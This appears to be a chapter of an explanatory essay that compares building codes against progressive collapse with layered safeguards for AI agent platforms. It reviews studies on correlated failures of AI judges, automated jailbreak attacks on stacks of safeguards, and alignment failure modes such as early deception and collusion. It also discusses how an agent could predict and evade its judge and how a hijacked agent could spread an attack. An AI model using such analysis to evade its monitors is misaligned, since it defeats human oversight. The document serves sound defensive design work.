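For the two judges in the table, g is 10.5% and n is 1.32, so the second judge adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and the judge, g is 11.9% and n is 2.06. Under the stricter count of misses, n ranged from 1.22 to 1.44 for pairs of judges and from 1.86 to 2.09 for the rule layer with one judge. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

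The number n is easy to misread when the layers differ greatly in quality. Suppose one layer misses 85.7% of cases, a judge misses 10.5%, and the weak layer catches nothing that the judge misses. The joint miss rate is still 10.5%, but the geometric mean of the two rates is 30%, so n comes to 1.87 even though the weak layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest value each combination could have, which is what it would score if the best layer's misses were a subset of every other layer's. In this example the lowest value is also 1.87, so the score is no evidence that the weak layer helps.

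The equivalent number of layers also doesn't measure how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all cases count as two, even though together they miss a quarter. The joint miss rate is more useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough, while the equivalent number of layers helps a designer see whether the layers protect less than they would if they failed independently.

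### Seven safeguards under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) reports tests of seven safeguards against deliberate attacks, whereas nobody was trying to defeat Yang's safeguards. The attacks were automated and meant to make a chatbot answer 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model trained to recognise unsafe requests and answers, two detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity, and an instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse.

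Three questions about combined safeguards are easy to confuse. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker targets each one separately. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same message, which the formula with φ describes. The third is how much gets through when someone attacks the whole stack of safeguards. A company most needs to answer the third, and answering the first two doesn't settle it.

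Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times against the chatbot with no safeguards, as a baseline for studying the requests that got past each safeguard. The attack succeeded on many of the same requests each time, with an average φ of 0.620 between runs. They called this the null level, because only a higher φ between two safeguards could be evidence of a weakness specific to that pair.

No pair of safeguards had a correlation between failures (φ) clearly above the null level. Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The largest excess over the null level was 0.026, smaller than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind that level. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected chatbot answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards failed together mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others,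 so a company that replaced one safeguard with a different type might gain little.

The pairs with the guard model had much lower φ values, at most 0.11. φ can't reach 1 when two layers have different miss rates, so it can be low even when their failures overlap as much as possible. The guard model let through 3% of attempts and one of the filters let through 72%, which limits φ to about 0.11. The measured value for that pair was 0.110, so nearly everything that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

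The test with identical messages was misleading in the opposite direction. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 messages, so each gave the same result as having no safeguard. Their φ was therefore exactly 1, which looked like a perfect shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, which would immediately reveal that these safeguards had no effect.

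They then attacked whole stacks. With six safeguards and no guard model, 57% of attempts succeeded. The prediction from separate tests, counting only the requests that had got past all six, would have been 47%. They also tested four pairs, and each pair let through at least as much as its stronger safeguard had alone. These results count against estimating a stack's strength from separate tests of its parts, even when the assessor knows which requests got past each part.

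A second kind of automated attack changed the ranking. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first and succeeded against the unprotected chatbot 22% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. But it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. The guard model, which had provided nearly all the protection against the first attack, provided little against the second. An assessor who had run only the first attack would have had no reason to expect this.

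The choice of chatbots limits how far these figures apply. The main one was Vicuna-7B and the other was Llama-2-7b-chat, both of which date from 2023 and are tiny by the standards of 2026. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the first attack succeeded so rarely that the null level varied between 0.17 and 0.50 from one pair of runs to another, which was too unstable to show whether any pair of safeguards exceeded it. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works best on weak defences, because a safeguard that almost never fails leaves too few failures to compare. The result for whole stacks did recur on Llama 2, where the six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests.

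### Comparing techniques before anyone can test them

Developers can't run these measurements on techniques intended for AI systems that don't exist yet. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead ask which conditions would defeat each technique. They begin with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide.

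Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for alignment, meaning ways to make AI systems behave as people intend. For each one they consider seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

- **High cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability jumps:** AI abilities become extreme or increase suddenly.
- **Early deception:** a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
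- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in many other situations.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Dangerous generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves differently elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
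|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model gives the ratings, using written principles | The five above, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The five above, and collusion |
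| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | High cost |
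| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, then trains a new system on the combined work | High cost, dangerous generalisation |

Dung and Mai were also unsure whether high cost is a problem for debate, and whether capability jumps and collusion are problems for Scientist AI. In their discussion, they say that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but their summary is more favourable to it.

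The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods share five of the seven failure modes. Using all three would therefore add less protection than using three techniques that fail independently. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, but nobody has shown that developers can combine them. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

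They call their analysis exploratory, and two features limit its use in a safety requirement. It doesn't estimate how often each condition occurs, so two techniques that share five rare failure modes could be safer together than two that share one frequent failure mode. It also depends on a list of conditions, so it can't reveal a shared weakness that nobody has thought of. Measuring φ avoids that problem because the assessor records only whether both layers missed a case, though someone still has to choose the cases.

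Dung told the magazine Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, means for AI. He was surprised that two academics outside the AI companies were among the first to attempt it.

### When an adversary looks for the overlap

A reader who commented on Foom's article made a more basic objection. An intelligent adversary can make failures coincide when they normally would not, and the reader argued that we can therefore learn little about more powerful AI systems from correlations between failures.

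In Yang's data, the rule layer and the judge both missed only seven of 560 harmful actions. But an attacker who discovered one of those seven could use it repeatedly, and the joint miss rate for that attacker's actions would be close to 100%, even though the safeguards had not changed. The miss rates and φ describe a particular mixture of cases, and the attacker chooses a different mixture. Alotaibi and Ahmed make a similar point about earlier research on redundant systems, which assumed that the mixture was fixed, even if unknown.

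The adversary might also be the AI agent. On the invented platform, the agents and the judge are versions of the same base model, so an agent that wanted to evade the judge might predict its verdicts by asking itself how an action looked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites findings that many pairs of models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models resembling themselves. An agent that could predict the judge well would make few failed attempts, so operators would have little to notice.

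Structural engineers face a similar objection to checking a building by removing one column at a time, because bombers don't choose columns at random or stop after destroying one. STRUCTURE magazine (2004) pointed out that the method doesn't correspond to any specific hazard, so it doesn't show how a building would perform against a real threat. It is meant only to add redundancy.

The 1995 bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City shows how far a real attack can exceed the test. The truck bomb was equivalent to about 1,820 kilograms of TNT. *Earthquake Resistance and Blast Resistance* (Hayes, Woodson and colleagues, 2004) describes how it destroyed one ground-floor column and caused two others to fail. The girder above couldn't carry the load across the gap, and about 42% of the building's floor area was lost. The blast directly caused roughly a tenth of that damage,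 and progressive collapse caused the rest.

The bomb might have brought down the Murrah building even if it had been designed to survive the loss of any one column. But the engineers who wrote single-column rules didn't promise protection against a bomb that large. *Progressive Collapse Basics* calls the collapse only "possibly disproportional" because the bomb was large enough to damage several city blocks.

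Hayes and colleagues also found evidence that general strengthening can help against a deliberate attack. They took the original design, strengthened it on paper to resist severe earthquakes without considering explosions, and calculated the effects of the same bomb. Two of their designs, which added strong frames or walls with window openings to the street side, greatly reduced the damage. In the version with walls, the bomb still shattered the nearest ground-floor support but left its neighbours standing. A third design put new walls inside the building, where they were less effective. Strengthening designed only for earthquakes could therefore help against a bomb, but it needed to be in a part of the building that the bomb affected.

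### Replies to the adversary objection

Littlewood and Strigini reply that an attack can be deliberate and still be uncertain to the defender. The system's owner may know it well but can't predict who will attack or how. Attackers face uncertainty too, because they know their own intentions but not everything about the system. Probability can express this uncertainty, even if some of the numbers have to be expert judgements.

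One recommendation is to measure detectors separately for each type of attack. Suppose detector A misses 2% of one type and 40% of another, while detector B has the reverse rates. If their misses are independent within each type, they jointly miss 0.8% of either type, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between types. Under the same assumption, two detectors with A's miss rates would jointly miss 0.04% of the first type but 16% of the second, and an attacker would choose the second. Using detectors with different strengths therefore reduces the worst-case joint miss rate from 16% to 0.8%.

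This only partly answers the objection, because the attacker may invent a type that the defender has not measured, or find a weak spot within a known type. But it suggests that an assessor should report the worst result across the types tested, as well as the average.

The protection an extra layer adds also depends on whether an attacker has to defeat each layer separately. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. Attacking all 13 buildings, or guessing a different password for each server, would take about 13 times as much effort as doing so for one. But if all the servers used the same software, an attacker who discovered a hidden way into it would need hardly more effort to break into all 13 than into one. If corrupting one server could corrupt the rest, the extra servers would make the system weaker,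 because the attacker could start with any of them.

Attackers may also have a limited number of attempts. Suppose an attacker knows nothing about the safeguards and submits harmful actions like those in Yang's tests. The attacker would need an average of 80 attempts to get one past the rule layer and the judge, but only 19 to get one past the two judges. If the company suspended the attacker after ten attempts, the chance of success would be about 12% for the mixed pair and 41% for the two judges. These figures are optimistic for the defender, because a real attacker would learn from each failure or practise on a private copy. The possibility of private practice is a reason to limit who can test the safeguards freely.

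Measurements on ordinary cases are better at ruling out a combination of safeguards than at proving that one is safe. If two judges often fail together when nobody is trying to defeat them, an attacker should easily find a shared weakness. But an attacker may also find one in a rule layer and a judge that rarely fail together on ordinary cases. The measurements are more reliable for accidents, such as the Anthropic incidents of 2026, in which nobody was searching for a gap in the safeguards.

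### What an added layer still buys

An added layer reduces the number of harmful actions that get through whenever it catches any that the existing layers miss. In Yang's tests, adding a second judge to the first cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%, while adding the rule layer instead cut it to 1.3%. The second judge was closely correlated with the first, but it may still be worth adding if its running costs are low.

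Adding safeguards can also bring almost no gain, and it may block legitimate work. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both effects on Vicuna. Under the first attack, the guard model alone let through 3.0% of attempts and all seven safeguards together let through 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard model alone. Some of the refused requests had passed every safeguard when each was tested alone, so the safeguards must have interfered with one another when combined.

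The second attack gives a reason for caution about keeping only the guard model and dropping the other six safeguards, though that might seem reasonable based on those figures. The instruction encouraging the chatbot to refuse did not help against the first attack, which succeeded 75% of the time with the instruction and 74% without any safeguard. But the second attack succeeded only 7% of the time with the instruction, compared with 19% with the guard model. Used alone, the instruction also made the chatbot refuse 39% of the harmless requests, more than any other safeguard did.

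## Strengthening what cannot be spared and stopping damage from spreading

A second layer helps only if it can do what the first layer does, and some parts of a building have no such substitute. If nothing else can carry a column's load, and losing the column would bring down more floor area than the limit allows, then the column is a key element and the designer has to make it hard to destroy.

### The 34-kilopascal load

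In Britain a key element must withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals (5 pounds per square inch) from any direction, equivalent to a weight of about 3.5 tonnes on each square metre. The designer checks one key element at a time.

The difficulty of meeting this requirement depends partly on the walls around the element. *Abnormal Loading on Buildings and Progressive Collapse* (Somes, 1973), a report for the US housing department, explains that the pressure also acts on anything attached to the element, which must carry that load too, up to the strength of the connections. On a column 0.4 metres wide and 3 metres high, the pressure produces a load of about 41 kilonewtons. If 6 metres of wall panel pass their load to the same column, the total rises fifteenfold, to 612 kilonewtons. A designer can reduce this load by using panels that blow out early or that span from floor to floor. Arup notes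 that tall buildings with vertically spanning cladding often meet the requirement easily, although a real bomb or vehicle may load a column much more severely.

The figure is a rounded estimate of the pressure that broke the flank wall at Ronan Point. The government first used it in its advice to councils in November 1968. According to Hansard, the MP Graham Page told the Commons in 1970 that the ministry had needed a figure in 1968 because it was offering grants to strengthen existing blocks. He complained that it had later used the same figure in a rule for new buildings of every kind without really considering the effects.

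Nicholas Ridley, an MP and civil engineer, said that the number had been "plucked out of the air by the civil servants" and had no basis in research, experience or theory. He also objected that designers who reduced the force of an explosion through better ventilation would get no credit. Page warned that the figure would give a false sense of security, since explosions don't push evenly in all directions. Freeson, the junior minister, replied that no better figure was available yet and that the Building Research Station was studying the subject.

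Ridley overstated his case, because the figure did come from experience, though only of a single explosion. Other explosions have been stronger. Somes describes a gas explosion under a row of 22 shops in Clarkston, Glasgow, with an estimated pressure of at least 7.3 pounds per square inch and possibly 14.6, which is between one and a half and three times the design load. The gas had collected in closed spaces below the shops, so conditions differed from those in a flat.

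The figure nevertheless spread and lasted. In 1970 the US National Bureau of Standards adapted the British rule for an experimental housing programme, where designers could use the 5-pound load only if absolutely necessary. In 2011 Arup found the same load in British guidance. *Guidance on the design for structural robustness* (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024), a report for the European Commission, notes that standards still often refer to it. The report advises caution when the event differs greatly from the Ronan Point explosion, especially if the key element's failure would have large consequences.

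Under earlier British guidance, designers were to allow for "at least" 5 pounds per square inch. Later editions dropped the words "at least", which turned the minimum into a target.

### The cliff edge

Arup's more basic objection to key elements is that they create a "cliff-edge". The loss of a key element is intolerable by definition, so any force that exceeds its strength will cause intolerable damage.

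Suppose a key column supports four bays of 36 square metres on each floor and can withstand exactly 34 kilopascals. The building would lose no floor area at 33 kilopascals, but at 35 it would lose 144 square metres on every storey that the column holds up. In a building with alternate load paths, a slightly larger force would usually cause only slightly more damage. Arup therefore treats key elements as a last resort. New York City's code allows this method only if alternate load paths aren't feasible, but Arup found no similar statement in most other codes.

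Designers can make the failure of a key element more gradual. In 2005 the US Defense Department began to require that a specially strengthened element be stronger in shear than in bending. If overloaded, such an element should deform and continue to carry some load, rather than break suddenly in shear and retain little strength. Arup found no equivalent rule in British guidance. Andre and colleagues recommend giving the structure around a key element some capacity to deform without breaking. They also recommend protecting very strong key members from corrosion and other ageing, because so much of the structure depends on them.

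### Key elements on the agent platform

On the hypothetical agent platform, the key elements are the parts whose loss would let damage exceed the set limits. If those limits are at most ten clients harmed and at most ten minutes to stop the agents, the key elements include the isolated environment, the limited credentials and the shutdown control.

The platform may also be unable to do without its AI judge, but the judge would make a poor key element because engineers can't strengthen it to a known level.

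The company should look for substitutes before it strengthens anything. Operators might be able to stop the agents without the shutdown control, by cancelling their credentials or cutting their network connection. If either method works within ten minutes, the shutdown control is no longer a key element. Finding a substitute for the isolated environment or the credentials is harder, because another safeguard would have to block the same access.

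For the parts that remain, the company needs a test equivalent to the 34-kilopascal load. It could set a fixed amount of expert attack, such as four specialists working for ten days with full documentation and the best AI tools on sale. The credentials would pass if the specialists couldn't open a second client's accounts, and the isolated environment would pass if they couldn't connect an agent to an unapproved system. The specialists would repeat the attack from several starting points, such as a hijacked agent, a client's login and a junior administrator's account, to imitate pressure "from any direction". Testing two parts from three starting points would take 240 working days of specialist time, which is another reason to have few key elements.

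An attack budget is a less stable measure than a pressure. A load of 34 kilopascals is the same today as it was in 1970, but ten days of attack can achieve more each year as tools improve. A part that passed last year could fail this year without having changed, so the company would have to repeat the test. Results may also vary more between two teams of attackers with the same budget than between two engineers who apply the same pressure to the same column.

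A fixed set of attacks is easier to repeat. Fokou (2026) used one in *PARALLAX* to test OpenParallax, his system for controlling what AI agents can do. He assumed an attacker had already taken over the agent, so he sent 280 harmful instructions straight to the boundary that was supposed to stop them. The default settings blocked all but three (98.9%), and the strictest settings blocked all 280. Other developers could run the same cases and compare results. But once a set like this is public, developers can build their systems to block those cases in particular, and an attacker will look for others.

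Neither method deals well with accidents such as the misconfiguration behind the Anthropic incidents of 2026. The company could therefore add a second conventional load, which is any single change that one administrator can make. The isolated environment fails the test if one wrong setting can connect the agents to the internet. An assessor can find out by checking each setting, without asking why anyone would change it.

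All these loads are arbitrary. Nobody can show that ten days is the right length for an attack, or that administrators make only one mistake at a time. But the alternative, requiring key elements to be "adequately secure", leaves each company to decide what is adequate. A stated load lets customers compare companies and exposes parts that are too weak to meet even a modest standard. Freeson's defence of the 5-pound load applies here too.

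Arup observes that meeting the 34-kilopascal load rule implies that a design is adequate, which "may be undeserved". An arbitrary figure is better than none if the rule presents it as a minimum and includes its origin and a replacement date. Otherwise, as this load's history shows, designers may still be using the figure decades later for threats it never represented.

### Ties and the evidence for them

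Ties take the opposite approach to key elements by connecting all the parts so that they can share a load, rather than making any one part exceptionally strong. Horizontal ties run across each floor in both directions and around its edge. Vertical ties run through the columns or walls, so that a floor can hang from the storey above if it loses the support below. The Institution of Structural Engineers proposed this method in 1968 as a simpler alternative to removing parts one at a time.

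The designer works out the strength of the ties from a formula. In the US Defense Department's version, which Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024), in *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*, used for a test building, the horizontal ties inside a floor must resist a pull of

F = 3wL

for each metre of the floor's width. Here w is the load on each square metre and L is the longer of the neighbouring spans. With a load of 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre and spans of 6 metres, F is 135 kilonewtons.

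The best evidence for ties comes from bombed buildings. Arup cites reviews of the large vehicle bombs in London and Manchester in the 1990s. Framed buildings that met the rules introduced after Ronan Point, including minimum ties, generally performed better than those from the war years and the decades before the rules changed. Somes describes an earlier case that supports continuity in general. In 1972 a bomb containing 280 pounds of gelignite blew away the walls of half an army building in Aldershot, but the building's reinforced concrete frame remained intact. Swedish tests on one-twentieth-scale models found that even moderately strong joints could greatly reduce the chance of collapse.

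This evidence can't isolate the effect of ties, because older and newer buildings differ in other ways and no two bombs load a building identically. Calculations for steel frames are much less favourable to ties. In a 2007 paper summarised by Arup, Byfield and Paramasivam estimated a safety factor below 0.2 for frames with fin-plate connections, meaning that the connections had less than a fifth of the strength they needed. In this common type of connection, bolts join the beam to a plate welded to the column. They concluded that ties would not prevent progressive collapse in steel-framed buildings.

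The weakness is that a floor has to sag a long way before it can hang from its ties. The pull in a hanging beam, wL²/(2d), falls to 3wL only when the sag d reaches one sixth of the span L. For 6-metre spans, that means a sag of one metre and a slope of about 9.5 degrees. If the floor hung equally in two directions, the sag would halve and the slope would be nearly 5 degrees. Arup cites research in which fin-plate connections broke at only 1.1 to 2.9 degrees.

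Engineers usually calculate a connection's tying strength as if the beam pulled straight. When the beam slopes, its bottom edge presses against the column and levers the bolts apart, so the connection may fail before the floor has sagged far enough for the ties to work. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that one common type of steel and concrete floor had only half the capacity it needed to survive the sudden loss of a column.

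Both sets of evidence may be right. The calculations deal mainly with frames and floors, while a real building also has walls and partitions that can carry some load. But Arup reports that modern buildings have fewer masonry walls, so the buildings that survived in the 1990s may be a poor guide to newer ones. Arup considers ties very beneficial as a minimum, although nobody can say how much robustness they add, and thinks that buildings at higher risk also need calculations. Better connections are also possible. In American tests, types designed for earthquakes rotated by 4.5 and 8 degrees before they began to lose strength.

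### Letting the damaged part break away

Some critics argue that tying a building together is counterproductive because tied buildings are easier to demolish. Arup rejects this, since demolition contractors deliberately weaken a structure before demolishing it. But a large accident can cause much of the same weakening, and a team at the Polytechnic University of Valencia has tested a design for such cases.

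Makoond and colleagues built a two-storey building of factory-cast concrete, 15 metres by 12. They made the connections between beams and columns strong enough to carry the floors if a small part of the building failed, but weaker than the columns. If a large part fell, the connections would break before it could pull down the columns beside it. They compare this to a lizard shedding its tail to escape a predator.

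They placed more than 8,000 sandbags on the three bays around one corner, on both floors, almost twice the load the Eurocodes specify for accidents. They then slowly removed two columns, one on each side of the corner column. The floors stayed up with little permanent damage, although most codes require a building to survive the loss of only one column. Next, a forklift pulled at the corner column until it folded. The three bays fell, the connections along their edge broke, and the other half of the building remained standing.

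Before the connections broke, the falling half pulled the rest of the building sideways. The movement was comparable to the limits engineers use when designing for an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years. Some steel reinforcement in the standing half stretched permanently, but Makoond and colleagues judged that people could still have left safely.

They also simulated a conventional design with full-strength connections. It survived the small loss too, but after the large one the falling bays pulled down everything else. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test itself because they never built the conventional version, though they did check their simulation method against the real collapse. Also, nobody had checked the conventional design's columns against the pull of a falling floor, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the connections alone. The ENDURE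 project later reported a similar test on a full-scale steel building, which lost three columns at once and kept nearly half its structure.

The engineer Uwe Starossek had already argued for dividing structures into compartments, which he calls segments. According to Andre and colleagues, he proposes two kinds of border between them. A weak border breaks so that one segment falls alone, as in the Valencia test, while a strong border stops a collapse that reaches it. Weak borders work best in large, low buildings. In a tall building, a falling segment lands on the floors below, so designers may instead install very strong floors at intervals.

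Continuity saves a structure when the remaining parts can carry the load of the lost one. It spreads the collapse when they can't, because the falling part stays attached and pulls on them. For a frame like the one in Valencia, a good connection has to meet two conditions:

force needed to bridge a small loss < strength of the connection < force that would break the column

If the first force is larger than the last, no connection can meet both conditions, and the designer has to strengthen the columns.

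This makes the quality of construction more important. Builders can normally add steel without doing harm, but here an unusually strong connection could prevent the building from separating. Makoond and colleagues chose factory-cast concrete partly because builders can follow the details more precisely. A finished building can differ greatly from its drawings, as at Ronan Point, where some of the joints contained newspaper.

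### Backup paths and separate permissions

The agent platform needs connections that pass on work so that one safeguard can take over from another, but connections that pass on access can spread damage.

Suppose the engineers worry that the credentials service will crash and stop all the agents. They create an emergency credential that opens every client's accounts, so that work can continue during an outage. This protects against a small failure, but a hijacked agent that obtains the emergency credential can reach all 2,000 clients, while its own credential would have limited it to one. A safer backup would be a second credentials service that applies the same limits.

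The company can also divide the credentials service into 200 separate services, each covering ten clients. An attacker who broke into one would reach only ten clients, which is within the damage limit, so no single service would be a key element. As with the internet's root servers, this works only if the services don't share an administrator account or a software flaw.

Connections that pass on work can also spread damage by overloading the part that receives it. If the judge fails closed, 100,000 actions a day go to reviewers who can handle 6,000, and careful review becomes impossible. A circuit breaker, a control that automatically cuts a connection at a set level, could prevent this by sending reviewers no more than 6,000 actions a day and making the rest wait. The setting has to meet the same two conditions as a connection in the Valencia building. It must be above the 5,000 actions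 reviewers receive on a normal day and no higher than the 6,000 they can review properly.

The platform carries out an average of 50 actions a day for each client. A breaker that suspended a client's agents after 200 actions would directly limit the damage a hijacked agent could do before someone looked at it. A single large payment could still be serious, so the company would also need a limit on how much money agents could spend. The breaker would have to run outside the agent, which could otherwise switch it off.

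Fokou's design separates permissions more strictly. The agent can propose an action but cannot carry it out itself. A separate program, the engine, checks each proposal and performs the ones it approves. Fokou compares this with operating systems, in which an ordinary program has to ask the system's core to do anything sensitive. Fokou treats every agent as if an attacker already controlled it, so the design doesn't rely on the agent's training.

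The same design limits how far one compromised agent can spread its influence. An agent can give tasks to child agents, but these can't create further agents or read their parent's memory, and they can communicate with one another only through a central coordinator. Fokou cites security tests in which an attack that began with one malicious piece of text spread from the first agent to 48% of those running alongside it. If the platform had one agent per client and all of them could exchange messages, a spread of 48% would affect 960 clients. Restricting messages to groups of ten agents would limit the damage to at most ten clients.

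Harm can also spread through data, as when an agent copies a client's passwords into an email. Fokou's system labels sensitive data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves between tools. The system can then block an email that contains the passwords, even if each earlier step looked harmless.

The engine is itself a key element because, as Fokou acknowledges, the security of the whole system depends on it. He runs it as a separate program that agents can't alter, and he assumes that an attacker can't modify it or interfere with its installation. His 280 cases tested whether the engine would stop a compromised agent, so they don't show what would happen if someone compromised the engine. A company that adopted this design would need to spend its budget for test attacks on the engine and on the staff and systems that update it.

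### The objection from complexity

Every breaker, backup and border is another part that can fail, so adding safeguards to a service might make it less safe. A similar problem arises in structural engineering, where Andre and colleagues note that giving a structure more supports and connections than it needs doesn't necessarily make it more robust, and that a feature that helps against one hazard may do harm in another.

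The objection applies to the platform's 200 credentials services. Suppose each service has a 1% chance each year of a mistake that exposes all its clients. A single service would average one mistake a century, exposing 2,000 clients. With 200 services, the company would expect two mistakes a year, each exposing ten clients. The average is 20 clients a year in both cases. Dividing the service limits the worst case but doesn't reduce the average harm. If the extra work made each service twice as likely to contain a mistake, the average would double to 40.

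A company might still prefer the 200 services, because it can compensate ten clients and learn from the mistake, while exposing all 2,000 at once might destroy the business. A limit on damage from a single failure also favours the divided system. But the benefit disappears if staff configure all 200 services with one script, because a mistake in the script could expose every client at once.

Circuit breakers have a different drawback, which is that they can stop work by mistake. If each client's breaker did this once in ten years, the platform would have 200 false stops a year. Operators might start to reset the breakers without investigating, and the breakers would then offer little protection.

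The objection is a good reason to prefer changes that remove something. If an agent doesn't need to make payments, removing its permission is simpler than adding a payment monitor and leaves one less thing to maintain. When the company does add a part, it should enter it in the register and test what happens when it fails, as with any other part. A breaker that fails open leaves the platform roughly as it was before, and one that fails closed stops one client's work. The emergency credential doesn't pass this test, because anyone who stole it could reach 2,000 clients, leaving the platform less safe than if the engineers had never created it.

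## Choosing between prescriptive and performance-based rules

A government that wants buildings to survive the loss of a column can tell designers what to build, tell them what result to achieve, or require them to manage the risk themselves. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) match these choices to stages in a firm's work. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, specifies the equipment or method the firm must use. A performance-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method open. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to analyse its risks and, in most versions, to follow its own plan for managing them.

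### One clause written three ways

A threat-agnostic requirement can take any of these forms. Here is one clause in three versions, with invented wording, for a building with columns every 6 metres:

- **Prescriptive:** "The builder must run continuous ties across every floor in both directions. They must resist a pull of 135 kilonewtons for each metre of floor width."
- **Performance-based:** "The designer must show that the loss of any one column would bring down no more than 15% of the floor area of any storey, or 100 square metres if that is less."
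- **Management-based:** "The owner must identify every part whose loss would cause a serious collapse, write a plan to limit the damage, carry it out, and review it every five years."

None of the three clauses mentions an explosion or a lorry. They differ in who makes the decisions and in what an inspector has to check. With the prescriptive clause, the government has already chosen ties, and an inspector can compare the steel with the drawings. But a builder can comply even if the connections would break before the ties could hold up the floor. The performance-based clause lets the designer use ties, arching or extra walls, but the inspector has to judge a calculation. With the management-based clause, the owner even decides what counts as serious, and the inspector has to judge a plan.

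A management-based rule can easily stop being threat-agnostic. American food-safety rules from the 1990s require meat processors to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, and correct the process whenever it exceeds a limit. Such a plan is only as complete as its list of hazards. The clause above avoids this problem by requiring the owner to start from the parts of the building.

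Performance-based rules also vary in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a workshop of American regulators and researchers, compares two possible rules for vegetation beside a railway. The loose rule prohibits vegetation that creates a fire hazard or obstructs the view, while the tight one requires it to be kept at least three feet from the track. England has both kinds of rule for building collapse, with a loose duty in the regulations and fixed limits in the official guidance.

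Tight rules are easier to check but can leave designers with little choice. Coglianese and colleagues note that a performance rule for a single pump may allow hardly any freedom. They add that even a broad rule for a whole nuclear plant may specify the computer modelling so closely that it has many of the drawbacks of a prescriptive rule. They therefore treat pure performance rules and pure design rules as ends of a spectrum. The American removal tests fall between the two, since they leave the structure to the designer but fix the load, the dynamic factor and the speed at which the column is removed.

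British building law has long combined prescriptive and performance-based rules through "deemed to satisfy" provisions. The law states a broad duty, and a code of practice describes a detailed way to meet it. An engineer who follows the code is deemed to have satisfied the duty, while one with a better method can instead show that it meets the duty. This gives engineers both certainty and freedom, as long as following the code achieves what the duty requires.

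### The Commons debate of March 1970

On 9 March 1970 the MP Austen Albu asked the House of Commons to annul the Fifth Amendment. He said he was speaking for members of the professional engineering institutions. Other MPs, including Nicholas Ridley, Renée Short and Graham Page, shared his main complaint. They wanted a functional duty to prevent progressive collapse, with codes of practice beneath it. According to Hansard, Ridley pointed out that the Ronan Point tribunal had recommended such a duty and that the amendment did not state it.

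Ridley thought fixed rules would stop design from developing. He argued that materials and methods changed so quickly that a design method written into law would be out of date within months. Engineers could revise a code of practice more easily. He also complained that the rule would make buildings with wide spans much more expensive.

Albu was also concerned about responsibility. Under a functional duty, he said, the owner is responsible for a safe design and entrusts it to a professional engineer. Under rigid rules, the building inspector has the final say but does not have to pay damages if the building collapses. Ridley trusted professional reputation, because an engineer whose building fell down would find it hard to get more work. He regretted that the tribunal had not named the designer of Ronan Point.

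Albu quoted an estimate that the amendment would cost the country £18 million to £20 million, and said the health service could save far more lives with the money. Reginald Freeson, the junior minister, suspected this figure came from the cost of strengthening existing blocks. His officials had looked at typical designs and expected little or no extra cost if designers considered the requirement from the start. But he offered no calculation, so neither side had good evidence on cost.

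Freeson also rejected the charge that the rule was rigid. The advisory committee had thought it fair to apply the rule to every form of construction, to avoid penalising any one of them. He said the requirements were in "fairly functional terms", which would let designers of different kinds of building meet them in different ways.

Each side was right about part of the rule. The removal test is a tight performance rule. It limits the damage without specifying how, and it treats concrete panels, steel frames and brick walls alike. The alternative, resistance to a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, is much narrower because it accepts only extra strength. Page's warning about false security also concerned this figure, so the critics' objections were stronger against it than against the removal test. The critics were also right that the amendment had no general duty beyond its specific figures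 to cover cases such as the loss of two columns at once.

But the critics' own remedy depended on good codes, and Albu admitted that existing codes had not kept up with research. He blamed confusion over who was responsible for them. He proposed giving more competent designers more freedom. Non-specialists could apply simple rules with large safety margins to low, conventional buildings, while qualified engineers would use more advanced codes with smaller margins. For novel designs, the owner would make a special application and take responsibility through the designer.

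Albu withdrew his motion and the amendment took effect. Fifteen years later the government adopted much of what the critics had wanted. The 1985 regulations for England and Wales stated general duties, and official guidance called the Approved Documents described ways to meet them.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

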